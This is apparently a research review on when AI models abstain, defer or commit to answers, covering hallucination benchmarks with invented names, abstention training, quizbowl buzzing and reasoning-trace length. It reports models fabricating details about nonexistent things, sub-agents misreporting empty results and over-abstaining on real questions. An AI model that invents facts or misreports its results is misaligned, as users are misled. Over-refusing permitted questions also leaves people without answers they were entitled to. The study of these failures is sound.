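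Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked models about things that do not exist. They recombined pieces of real names into 62,411 plausible new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any description of such a thing is made up, so the test needs no answer key. They tested 23 models, six of them on the full set. Of those six, Llama 3.1 8B answered as if the thing existed on 7.3% of the questions, and Gemma 3 12B did so on 73.3%.

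Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly went along with an invented technical term 6% of the time when asked whether the term existed, but supplied a meaning 42% of the time when asked what it meant. An abstention rate therefore depends partly on how much the question takes for granted.

Jung and Gonen also checked whether the models that abstained most were better at telling real names from invented ones. Many models abstained far more on invented names than on common real ones. But the three models that abstained most on invented names also tended to decline more questions about real names, so part of their good result probably came from a general reluctance to answer. On a test with only invented names, this lower threshold for abstaining would have looked like skill.

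Their evidence on reasoning is mixed. Reasoning models made things up more often than ordinary ones, as in AbstentionBench, but GPT-OSS-20B did so less often on its medium reasoning setting than on its low one. On questions about what a term meant, its rate of invention fell from 55% to 41%. Part of this fall could be an artefact, because the rates cover only the questions the model finished, and at higher settings it often ran past its token limit without answering.

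Search also seemed to help with invented names, unlike with unanswerable questions in general. Jung and Gonen noticed that when commercial chatbots search for such a name, they often find nothing and then decline to answer. This fits the over-searching study, in which models abstained more when the search results indicated that no answer existed. When a search returns loosely related pages instead, the model has material for an answer.

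An abstention can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that had declined to describe an invented thing and found that 11 made false claims about something related. One model doubted that the invented Delta Air train crash was well known, then described a different accident that had not happened either.

### Doubt that does not reach the answer

Models often show signs of doubt before they give a firm answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning traces than in the final replies. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, but their answers don't state this.

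Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause inside the network. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that could begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know". They measured this margin at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. In ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin predicted whether the model would answer or abstain with 97.6% accuracy.

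The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, so the models detected the difference. Yet it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41% across models.

To find which parts of the network produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. They then added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. Most gates opened or closed under this pressure, but typically about 5% resisted it. The parts with those gates make up what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit. Parts that push towards answering act in earlier layers than parts that push towards abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the outcome.

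Weakness may not be the whole explanation. Making the parts that favour answering ten times stronger nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions, but making the parts that favour abstaining a thousand times stronger barely reduced the number of unsupported answers. A small classifier that uses the circuit's activity as input was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at deciding when to answer.

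These models had little room to reason because their replies were limited to 256 tokens. In that setting, the choice to abstain was nearly settled before the first token, so the speed of an "I don't know" would be a poor measure of the model's effort.

When a model does write a long trace, an outside program can act on the doubts it expresses. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compiled 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that turn up when a problem lacks information. Every 250 tokens, their program divides the number of these phrases so far by the length of the trace. If the result passes a threshold, the program halts the model, which can then abstain or ask for the missing details.

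The program sets its threshold using only solvable problems. Suppose it has 99 traces from such problems and may wrongly halt at most 5% of solvable questions. It records the highest density of doubtful phrases in each trace, sorts the 99 figures and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new trace from the same kind of problem is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. The guarantee weakens when users ask other kinds of questions. In tests on 12 reasoning models, the method's largest gains were in mathematics.

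### Training a model to give up

A developer can also account for the harm of mistakes during training. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Success earned 1, an error earned 0, and a safe fallback such as "I don't know" earned an amount c between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of success, an attempt earns p on average, so it is worth making when p is above c. This is Chow's rule again, with c = 0.75 equivalent to a penalty of 3 for an error.

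The usual training methods handled the option to decline badly. In one maze, a small network could head for a distant goal or an easily reached safe square. When the safe square earned a reward of 0.4, the network soon went there every time. When the reward was 0.1, its use of the safe square fell towards zero. Arora and colleagues proved that the training signal fades as any one outcome becomes dominant. A network that nearly always gives up has few successes to learn from, so it keeps giving up.

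Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm of the chance of success falls without limit as that chance approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model away from giving up altogether. The logarithm also slightly changes the best policy. If a share p of the model's attempts at a problem succeed, the model maximizes the formula by always trying when p is at least c, and trying with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p) when p is lower. With c = 0.8, it would still attempt an almost hopeless problem about one time in five, whereas under Chow's rule it would always abstain.

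The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems at five values of c, adding a sentence to each problem to indicate how cautious the model should be. For c = 0.8 the sentence was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, switching from the boldest sentence to the most cautious cut errors from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while the share of problems solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

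These figures show that an abstention rate can have little to do with what a model knows. With the same weights, the model abstained on fewer than 21% of the problems after one sentence and on at least 73% after another. (Lighter training or steering a model's internal activity can also shift the rate.) Even at its most cautious, the model was right on at most two-thirds of the problems it answered. Chow's rule at c = 0.8 would require more than 80%, so the model still answered too often by that standard.

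The caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, a score that combines recall with precision (the share of abstentions that were warranted) rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8, although the training had used only mathematics. In Minesweeper, rewarding the model for stopping safely even raised its success rate. With c = 0.5, a model won 77.4% of 500 puzzles and hit a mine in 6.0%, while a model trained without that reward won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Most of the second model's errors came late in the game, when guessing was often the only way left to get any reward.

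### Handing the question over

Abstention leaves the person who asked without an answer, whereas *deferral* passes the question to a person or another system. The best choice then depends on the other party as well. Let q be the chance that the other party is right, and let handing over cost h points in time or money. With a fine of k for mistakes on either side, the system should keep the question when

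p > q − h/(1 + k)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and handing a question over earns the other party's score minus 0.2. A system should then keep any question on which it is less than 5 percentage points less likely to be right than the other party. If it is 90% sure, it should defer to a specialist who is right 99% of the time. If it is 60% sure, it should keep the question rather than defer to a colleague who is right half the time. If it can also abstain for 0 points, it should abstain in the second case, because neither party reaches the 75% accuracy needed to break even. Frequent deferral may mean that a system is weak or that it has excellent colleagues.

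Whether handing questions over improves the score depends on how well the other party answers the questions it receives, which may be harder than average. Suppose model A from the earlier example answers the 50 questions it finds easy and passes the other 50 to a person. The pair scores 92.5 out of 100 if the person gets 90% of those right, but only 77.5 if the person gets 60% right, which is less than the 82.5 that A would have scored alone. *Learning to defer* means training a system to compare its own likely accuracy with the other party's on each question, using examples that record the other party's answers as well as the correct ones.

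When an AI system declines a request from another AI system, it can explain what should happen next. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) concerns an assistant for online merchants at the e-commerce company Shopify. A coordinating model passes each request to a smaller specialist model, or *sub-agent*. The sub-agents tended to attempt requests they could not fulfil. Privacy and compliance policies leave one of them without any filter for gender or age. When asked for male customers between 30 and 50, it searched for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old", and the assistant told the merchant that there were no such customers.

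The researchers retrained the sub-agents to decline with one of four labels and a short reason. If the label is "ambiguous query" or "insufficient input", the coordinator asks the merchant a question. If it is "missing capability", the coordinator can explain what the tool cannot do, and if it is "misrouting", the coordinator sends the request to a different sub-agent. The labels also make refusals easier to interpret as evidence of competence, because only "missing capability" points to a limit of the sub-agent. An ambiguous query is a fault in the request, and misrouting is usually the coordinator's mistake.

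In a test on 4,000 requests, retraining raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four labels in the prompt, without retraining, gave only 70.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from the sub-agent that selects groups of customers, which should have refused about 24% of its requests. The sub-agent that analyses sales should have refused fewer than 2%, and its results hardly changed.

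These refusals are cheap talk, since a sub-agent loses nothing by sending one. They can still be informative because, as Farrell and Rabin explained, the sender has nothing to gain by misleading the receiver. One company trains both the coordinator and the sub-agents, and it wants the merchant to get a correct response. If the sub-agents came from competing suppliers and were paid for each request they accepted, they would have a reason to overstate what they could do.

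Even without that temptation, the sub-agents sometimes failed to decline. Experts reviewed 2,000 requests from June 2026 and found that the sub-agents had declined only 70% of the requests they should have, though 93% of their refusals were justified.

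## Answering before all the clues are out

In the quiz game quizbowl, players can reconsider whether to answer after every new clue. A moderator reads out several sentences that all describe the same thing. A player who recognises what is being described can *buzz*, which stops the reading, and must then answer at once. The clues begin with obscure facts and get easier. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about an opera. Its first sentence says that the librettist appeared at the premiere as a character who asks for a glass of wine as his dying wish. The last sentence asks for the Mozart opera "titled for an enchanted woodwind instrument". Most people who have heard of *The Magic Flute* could answer at the end, but few could after the first sentence.

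Question writers work hard to protect this order, because an easy clue near the start would remove the advantage of knowing the harder clues after it. They save well-known facts for the end and make sure that even the first clue fits only one answer, so that a player who knows the subject has no reason to hesitate between two.

The American television quiz *Jeopardy!* also has buzzers, but they work only after the host has finished reading. A player who presses too soon cannot buzz again for a fraction of a second. By then everyone who knows the answer is ready to buzz, so the player with the fastest reflexes wins. When IBM's computer Watson played the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, it received an electronic signal at the moment the buzzers went live, while the two men had to watch for a light. Jennings later agreed with an interviewer who compared this part of the show to a "crappy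 video game" (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019, *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*).

Watson's speed on the buzzer therefore revealed little about its knowledge. Quizbowl avoids this problem by measuring time in clues. In QANTA, a series of quizbowl contests for people and AI systems, two systems often buzz at the same word. When they do, QANTA's *Human-AI Cooperative QA Leaderboard* (2026) gives the point to the one that costs less to run, regardless of speed.

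Interruptions also help a test separate strong systems from weak ones. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger simulated how many ordinary questions a test needs to rank two systems with 95% confidence. About 2,500 were enough when every question was challenging but possible. When three-quarters were too easy, too hard or wrongly marked, the test needed 15,000. In quizbowl, even a question that both systems eventually get right can separate them, because one may answer it sooner.

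### What a buzz is worth

The first team to buzz earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 5 for a wrong one. A wrong answer also ends that team's part in the question, and the other team can hear the remaining clues. If a team has probability p of being right, buzzing earns it on average

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

The expected score from answering is above zero when p, the probability of being correct, is more than one-third. This is Chow's rule with a penalty half the size of the reward. QANTA's *Human Rules* (2026) gives roughly the same break-even point. But the rule treats not answering as worth zero, while a quizbowl team that stays silent may still get to answer after the next clue.

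Suppose a team is 60% sure of its answer. Buzzing now is worth 4 points. One more clue would make the team 90% sure, and a buzz would then be worth 8.5 points if no rival had answered first. If rivals answer first 40% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 8.5 = 5.1 points, so the team should wait. If they answer first 60% of the time, waiting is worth only 3.4 points, so the team should buzz. The two choices are worth the same when rivals answer first about 53% of the time. The team knows the same amount in both cases, so the timing of its buzz reflects its beliefs about its rivals as well as its knowledge.

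The rivals' points matter too, since the team is trying to finish ahead of them. Suppose the rivals are always right when they get to answer. Buzzing now then adds nothing to the team's lead on average, because the 4 points it expects to gain are offset by a 40% chance of giving the rivals 10. Waiting adds an average of 0.5 points to the lead if the rivals buzz first 40% of the time, but loses 3 if they do so 60% of the time. Buzzing now is better once the rivals' chance of buzzing first exceeds 43%. This threshold is lower than when only the team's own points count, so the team should buzz early against more opponents.

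A team has reason to wait when its opponent is likely to answer wrongly. Rodriguez and colleagues describe an ideal player who can foresee an opponent's mistakes and waits for them. The opponent then loses 5 points and drops out of the question, and the ideal player can listen to every remaining clue before answering. QANTA's rules also remove the penalty for a wrong answer once the other team is out, so the remaining team has no reason to hurry. A very late buzz in that position doesn't show how much the team knew earlier.

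People take their opponents into account. The system that Rodriguez and colleagues entered in exhibition matches ignored its opponents, but the people who played against it usually adapted to its tendencies, such as an early weakness on popular culture.

Good timing is also a separate skill from knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues built their system in two parts, a *guesser* that always has a best answer and a *buzzer* that decides when to give it. They paired the same guesser with several buzzers and used records of people playing online to estimate how often each pair would beat an average human player to the right answer. A buzzer that answered once the guesser's confidence passed a fixed threshold interrupted far too early, and its estimate was 1.3%. A trained buzzer that also took into account whether the guess had stayed the same over recent clues reached 30.2%. A perfect buzzer, which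 answered as soon as the guesser had settled on the right answer, would have reached 50.2%.

Organisers can remove the influence of rivals by fixing in advance how many fewer points a later answer earns. QANTA's *Computer Rules* (2026) awards 10 points for a right answer in the last quarter of a question, 13 for one in the first quarter, and 15 for one at the first opportunity. It lists no penalty for a wrong answer, which earns nothing. A system that expects to be 90% sure by the end can expect 9 points from waiting until then. It does better to answer in the first quarter if it is more than 69% sure, or at the first opportunity if it is more than 60% sure. Its timing then depends on what it knows now and what it expects to learn.

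### Clues that are hard for people

An early right answer shows deep knowledge only if the early clues are hard for whoever is answering. Question writers judge difficulty by what people know, and different clues may be easy for a machine. Rodriguez and colleagues found one question that all their models answered after a single sentence. It asked for the holders of a title, one of whom had "commissioned a set of miniatures". A question in the training data contained nearly the same words, so the models needed no special knowledge of Mughal emperors to make the match.

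Judging two systems by their early answers can favor the one that is less competent on complete questions. Rodriguez and colleagues compared BERT, an early language model, with a search program that looked for similar wording in old questions. After one sentence, BERT was right on 9.3% of the test questions and the search program on 6.2%. With the whole question, BERT was right on 47.0% and the search program on 54.5%.

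Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, tried to make clues run from hard to easy for machines as well as people. Their writers saw what the language model GPT-3.5 would guess after each sentence and reworked sentences that revealed the answer too soon. The 243 finished questions got easier for both people and machines as more clues appeared. GPT-4 answered 7% of the questions correctly with a fifth of the clues and 52% with all the clues.

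Models did best when a clue contained a name closely tied to the answer, even an obscure one. The protein TRF2 led them to telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, and the neighbourhood of Midwood led them to Brooklyn. They did worse when a clue described something, such as a piece by Ravel, without naming it. So when a model answers correctly early, a rare name may have given the answer away.

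### Models that buzz too soon and too late

Sung and colleagues used their questions in 93 live matches among 17 teams of experienced players and three language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B-Instruct. People faced a model in 55 of the matches and other people in the rest. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the results are better evidence about how to measure timing than about current systems.

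The researchers worked out in advance where each model would buzz. They showed it the first few words of a question, took its best guess and added up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave the guess's tokens. They recorded a buzz if the total was above −0.03, meaning the model gave those exact words a probability of at least 97%. Otherwise they added a few more words and tried again. For Mistral the limit was −0.05, or about 95%. In the match, the moderator stopped reading at the recorded point, so server speed did not affect the result.

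GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers much more often than the human teams, especially early in the questions. Players called GPT-4 "too aggressive", whereas Mistral, the weakest of the three, often buzzed late. For most of a typical question, the best models guessed more accurately than three-quarters of the people surveyed. Yet most human teams had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes, so the models' problem was largely timing.

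Some of the models' early errors may be due to the researchers' thresholds, which were chosen to suit ordinary quizbowl questions and then applied to questions designed to provoke confident mistakes. Higher thresholds would have prevented some of these errors, but they would also have made the models buzz even less often when they were right, which was already a problem. Sung and colleagues also asked 15 players to write down a guess after every clue and note whether they would buzz. On most questions, players chose to buzz more than 50% of the time when their guess was right, while models did so less than 45% of the time. No single threshold could fix both the early errors and the missed chances to buzz, because the models' confidence did not separate right guesses from wrong ones well enough.

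To put a number on this, the researchers devised a score called CALSCORE. For each clue, they multiply the model's confidence c by g, which is 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. They then multiply the result by 1 − h, where h is the share of human teams' buzzes up to that point that were correct. This gives more weight to clues that come before people have worked out the answer, when a confident mistake is most likely to mislead them. The score for a question is

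CALSCORE = 1 − r(average of (1 − h) × g × c)

where r rescales the average to lie between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a model is wrong with 80% confidence on a clue where h is 0, then right with 80% confidence on one where h is 0.5. The two answers would cancel out without the human weighting, but the weighting makes the early mistake count twice as much as the later success. They contribute −0.8 and +0.4, for an average of −0.2.

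CALSCORE is not a pure measure of calibration, however. Before the human weighting, a model with probability p of being right gains c × (2p − 1) on average from stating confidence c. When p is 0.7, stating 70% confidence earns 0.28 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.4. A model can therefore raise its average score by stating 100% confidence in guesses that are more likely right than wrong, and 0% in the rest. The score also depends on competence, because a perfect score requires the right answer from the start.

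The ranking of models depended on how confidence was measured. GPT-4 came first of six models when it stated its confidence as a number, and third when the researchers calculated it from token probabilities, which were also the basis for its buzzes in the matches. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), which reuses the GRACE questions, includes another method, in which the model is given the clues so far and a proposed answer, and asked whether the clues are sufficient to conclude that the answer is correct. That is closer to what a player needs to decide, because an answer can be the best guess available long before the clues rule out the others.

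### Teammates with a mute button

People who play alongside an AI system can learn from its buzzes whether to trust its timing. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 24 matches in which 23 expert players in nine teams chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. The tournaments took place in June 2025, according to QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*. Most of the AI agents ran on models from that time or earlier, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

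An AI teammate could buzz without asking anyone. If it was wrong, the whole team lost 5 points, could not try again, and missed the chance at a three-part bonus question worth up to 30 points. When one question began with a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, an AI agent buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked the moderator to mute it. Muting barred an agent from buzzing for the rest of the game, but its team could still see its suggestions on bonus questions.

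The AI agents were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes and the people on 20.0%. That gap alone does not prove that the agents buzzed too early, because that depends on whether the team would have done better if the agent had kept quiet. An agent that is right 70.6% of the time gains about 5.6 points per buzz on average, even if it loses 5 points for every mistake. Players who buzz on harder clues should also expect more errors.

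Gor and colleagues estimated this by replaying the games with different muting decisions. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have earned by leaving their AI teammates active throughout. They captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance what every agent would do. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points that its agents would have won. (The estimates are uncertain because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly had the agent stayed silent.)

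When a team mutes an agent, it is also deciding when to stop collecting evidence. Teams muted later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases, often after the agent had lost them points. In another 18%, they muted too early, by an average of nearly 10 questions in a 20-question game. Some delay is unavoidable because a team has to see an agent make mistakes before it can tell bad timing from bad luck.

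Players knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", but they worked out fairly well which ones were good. In the in-person tournament, the order in which teams picked agents had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the share of each agent's buzzes that were right. In the online tournament the correlation was 0.67, and each tournament had eight agents. The players had seen the moderator rule on each buzz, and on bonus questions they had also seen the agents' reasoning. The agents' stated confidence was much less useful. When people and agents disagreed on a bonus question, picking the answer by confidence did little better than chance.

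### A 90% threshold and 72.5% right

The 2026 contest added pictures to the clues. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the entry with the highest overall score on the contest's leaderboard. Its buzzing agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model already well behind the best available, and the whole evaluation cost 14 cents. After each new piece of the question, the agent gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right. It buzzed once that probability reached 0.90.

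The agent buzzed when its confidence passed 90%. It buzzed on 94.2% of the questions and was right on 72.5% of those buzzes. If its confidence had been calibrated, at least 90% would have been right, so it was overconfident by at least 17.5 percentage points. The high threshold delayed its answers but seldom prevented them, because its confidence eventually passed 90% on nearly every question.

Repeated chances to buzz may explain part of the gap. A system that reconsiders after every clue answers the first time its confidence crosses a threshold, even if the rise is a passing error. Suppose the system's confidence in a wrong guess has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold after each clue. If the errors are independent, the chance that it crosses at least once in 15 clues is 26%. A confidence score that looks well calibrated when tested at one fixed point in each question can therefore be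 too high when the system chooses to answer.

The developers had also picked the threshold using only a few practice questions. The agent got 25% of answers right at a threshold of 0.75, 75% at 0.85 and 100% at 0.90, but with so few questions, a perfect result could easily be luck. At the lower thresholds, the agent often chose a close relative of the right answer, such as Frodo for Bilbo. It also became too confident when it saw an isolated number, so Das and Provath told it to keep its confidence low until a name, a formula or several other clues supported the number.

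Even with these errors, the agent's buzzes were right 72.5% of the time, well above the one-third break-even point. The leaderboard awards 1 point for a right answer and deducts half a point for a wrong one, so the agent would have averaged 0.55 points per question if every buzz had counted. Its actual score was 0.238. The leaderboard replays recorded human games and gives no credit for an answer that comes after the human's, so a high threshold can also lower the score.

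Another entrant's buzzing agent scored slightly higher, at 0.246, but was not paired with a bonus agent. A third entrant had the best bonus agent on the leaderboard, but its buzzing agent lost points overall, scoring −0.052. These two agents may have used different models. The contest awards prizes using a separate score that accounts for each system's size, so the leader in this table won't necessarily win.

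### Conditions that are rare outside a quiz

Timing is informative in quizbowl because everyone gets the same clues in the same order, with the hardest first. A person who consults a chatbot usually supplies the whole question at once, so the chatbot has no chance to answer early. Medical diagnosis is closer to quizbowl, and Rodriguez and colleagues compare buzzing in to a doctor ordering tests until the cause of an illness is clear. But tests do not arrive in order of difficulty, and two doctors may order different ones, so a doctor who decides after fewer tests may simply have begun with the most revealing one.

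Test designers can also order clues from harder to easier in other subjects. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger suggest showing a picture at increasing resolution and recording when a system recognises it. Writing such clues is more difficult for some questions, such as one asking for the logarithm of 64 in base 4.

Timing also depends on how much a team stands to lose by answering wrongly or by waiting. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a team should guess as soon as it fears that a rival will answer. It should wait for the last clue if there are no rivals and no extra points for speed. Quizbowl players and anyone interpreting their timing know the scoring rules and whether there are rivals before the game starts. The user of an ordinary AI assistant seldom knows what its developer rewarded or penalized in training.

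Of these conditions, a known answer may be the rarest. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger concede that trivia questions are unnatural because, as in an examination, the person asking already knows the answer. Genuine questions are often ambiguous. One widely used collection includes a question about the year the US hockey team won the Olympics. It accepts 1960 and 1980 but leaves out the women's team's wins in 1998 and 2018. A system that took longer to answer that question might have detected more of the ambiguity than one that answered instantly.

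In the GRACE matches, GPT-4 and the best human teams both buzzed early but differed in how often they were right. The moderator could rule on each buzz within seconds because the answer was already known. Someone who asks an AI system a question because they do not know the answer sees only that the reply came early, which means little unless they also know whether it was right.

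## Does a short reasoning trace mean a right answer?

A reasoning model writes its trace one token at a time and stops when it produces a token that marks the end of the trace or reaches its token limit. It learns when to produce that token through training, which makes the token more likely after some stretches of text and less likely after others, rather than from a programmed threshold.

Many developers train reasoning models by rewarding right answers and ignoring length. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a simple model. A question needs K successful steps. At any point the system can attempt a step, write something idle such as another check, or stop. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the system earns a reward only if it has completed K steps when it stops. Zhai, Yan and colleagues conclude that no system with a finite average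 trace length is optimal, because another attempt carries no penalty and might help.

That conclusion is too strong. The proof assumes that the number of attempts does not depend on how they turn out. A system that can tell when it has completed K steps can stop there and always be right, after an average of K/p attempts, or 12 if K is 6 and p is 0.5. The argument still holds for a system that cannot tell whether it has finished. A reward that ignores length gives such a system no reason to stop while it has any doubt, or to leave out idle text.

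A trace may be long because the question needs many steps, because the AI system often fails at them, or because it adds unnecessary text. Token count is still the closest equivalent to response time in the drift-diffusion model, because server load hardly changes how many tokens the system writes. It is an imperfect measure of effort, since systems divide text into tokens differently and may write much of a trace after the answer is fixed.

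### Three claims about short traces

People who call a short trace a good sign may mean that a model does better on the questions it answers briefly, that its shorter attempts at the same question are more often right, or that models which write less are more competent. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

Suppose a model always writes 1,000 tokens on an easy question and gets it right nine times out of ten. On a hard question it always writes 5,000 tokens and is right three times out of ten. Length can't separate right from wrong attempts at the same question, because it never varies within a question. But if a tester pools ten attempts at each question and ranks shorter ones higher, the AUROC is 0.81. The score is above the chance level of 0.5 only because the two questions differ in length and accuracy. A second model that wrote 500 tokens on each question and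 got both wrong would have shorter traces than the first model but lower accuracy.

### One model, many questions

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested six reasoning models built on versions of Qwen2.5. The models answered questions from ten datasets covering trivia, science, medicine and other subjects, with 1,000 questions from each. Averaged over the datasets, trace length had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.76, depending on the model and the prompt. For the ordinary Qwen2.5 models the range was 0.56 to 0.63. Results on single datasets ran from 0.49, which is no better than guessing, to 0.85. (A 2026 version of the paper gives averages of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*.)

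Trace length predicted whether an answer was right about as well as the model's own confidence rating, and combining the two usually worked better than using either alone. For OpenThinker2, one of the larger models, confidence rated from 0 to 100 had an average AUROC of 0.73, and trace length had 0.74. Devic and colleagues put both on the same scale and added them, which gave 0.77. Across the four larger models, this sum was the best of the three signals in 110 of 120 comparisons. Length also worked when the prompt did not mention confidence, so an observer who can see the trace can use its length without asking for a rating.

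The obvious explanation is that hard questions cause both long traces and mistakes. To check this, the researchers tested OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics problems that another language model had graded for difficulty. Within each grade, length still separated right from wrong answers better than chance, so it reflects more than a general difficulty rating. But it may reflect only how hard each problem was for OpenThinker2, because each grade covers a range of problems and a problem that is easy for one model may be hard for another.

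Multiple-choice tests limit the AUROC that even a perfect signal can reach, because nothing in a model's output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest from four options. It will get about 10 of those 40 right. A perfect signal would rank the 60 known answers above every wrong one, but it would rank the 10 lucky guesses above the wrong answers no more often than chance. Its AUROC would be (60 + 10 × 0.5)/70, or about 0.93.

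The limit is lower for weaker models because a larger share of their right answers are lucky guesses. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi derives the limit and applies it to Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test with four options per question. The model was right 38.6% of the time, so about 53% of its right answers were probably guesses, and no signal could exceed an AUROC of 0.735. An AUROC of 0.65 would be mediocre on open-ended questions but quite good in this case.

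When a model has to work out an open-ended answer, length can be a much better guide. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Althoubi found AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 for length across eight model configurations. On four other tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22. Length had the largest drop of any signal in six of the eight configurations and nearly tied for the largest in the other two. An operator who tunes a length cutoff on one kind of question therefore cannot assume it will work on another.

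### The longest traces

An AUROC reduces the relationship between trace length and correctness to one number, which can hide the lengths at which errors occur. Zhai and colleagues had four models attempt 150 MATH-500 problems three times each. They sorted each model's 450 traces by length, divided them into ten equal groups and calculated the accuracy of each group.

| Model | Mean words, shortest to longest tenth | Right: shortest tenth | Best tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth |
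|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 141 to 4,525 | 80% | 93% | 62% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 188 to 4,727 | 84% | 91% | 51% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 538 to 7,074 | 84% | 93% | 67% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 483 to 8,898 | 93% | 100% | 69% | 84% |

None of the four models was most accurate on its shortest traces. DeepSeek-R1 did best in the third and fourth length groups, with traces of roughly 250 to 320 words, and R1-Distill-7B did best in the third. Both did far worse on their longest traces. Zhai and colleagues think that an unusually long trace from either of these models means it is struggling, and that QwQ and Qwen3 habitually write long traces.

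They call Qwen3's accuracy essentially flat, but the figures look more like a dip. Accuracy fell from 100% in the second group to 69% in the ninth, then recovered to 84% in the last. Each group has only 45 traces, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but a drop of 31 points is too large for that. Qwen3's accuracy did vary with trace length, but the longest traces were not the least accurate.

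Some of the contrast between models may come from the token limit, which the researchers set at 8,192. A trace that reaches the limit may end without an answer, which counts as wrong. This could explain part of DeepSeek-R1's collapse. But Qwen3's longest traces averaged 8,898 words, which would not normally fit into 8,192 tokens, so the limit does not seem to have restricted all four models equally.

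The collapse isn't entirely due to the hardest problems having the longest traces. The researchers kept only the DeepSeek-R1 traces that were no longer than the median for problems at the same difficulty level. Accuracy was 87.6% among these traces, compared with 79.8% overall. As with the difficulty grades in Devic and colleagues' check, each level still contains easier and harder problems.

Longer traces sometimes go with better results. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) asked models to identify causes and effects in documents and scored them by F1, which rewards finding the true links without adding false ones. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 in the longest. Most of the other models also did slightly better with longer traces, but the correlations were below 0.2, and only those for Kimi K2 and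 DeepSeek-R1 were statistically significant.

Longer traces may help on this task because a model that works through more of a document can find more links. A mathematics problem has one answer, and a model that is still writing after 4,000 words has often failed to find it. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. Because the relationship differs between tasks, an observer needs to know whether longer traces go with right or wrong answers on a given task before using length as a signal.

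### Does reasoning training create the signal?

Devic and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason changes the relationship between response length and correctness. They found that length was a weak signal of correctness in ordinary Qwen2.5 models and a stronger one in the reasoning models built from them. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, an ordinary model's responses averaged 755 characters when right and 886 when wrong. For the reasoning model Skywork-OR1, the averages were 2,666 and 4,601.

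One possible cause was the way GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, divides the reward or penalty for each response by the response's length. This gives a long wrong answer a milder penalty per token than a short one. The researchers trained a small model with GRPO and with a variant without this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant. The division is therefore not needed for the effect, but the gains from this short training were small in both cases.

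Althoubi disputes the broader conclusion. The study tested Qwen3 models at two sizes, each with reasoning switched on and off without changing the weights, along with two Olmo models that reason and two Gemma models that do not. Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 responses. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be a stronger signal with reasoning, but on MATH-500 its average AUROC was 0.872 for the four configurations that reasoned and 0.878 for the four that did not. The highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training by Althoubi's account.

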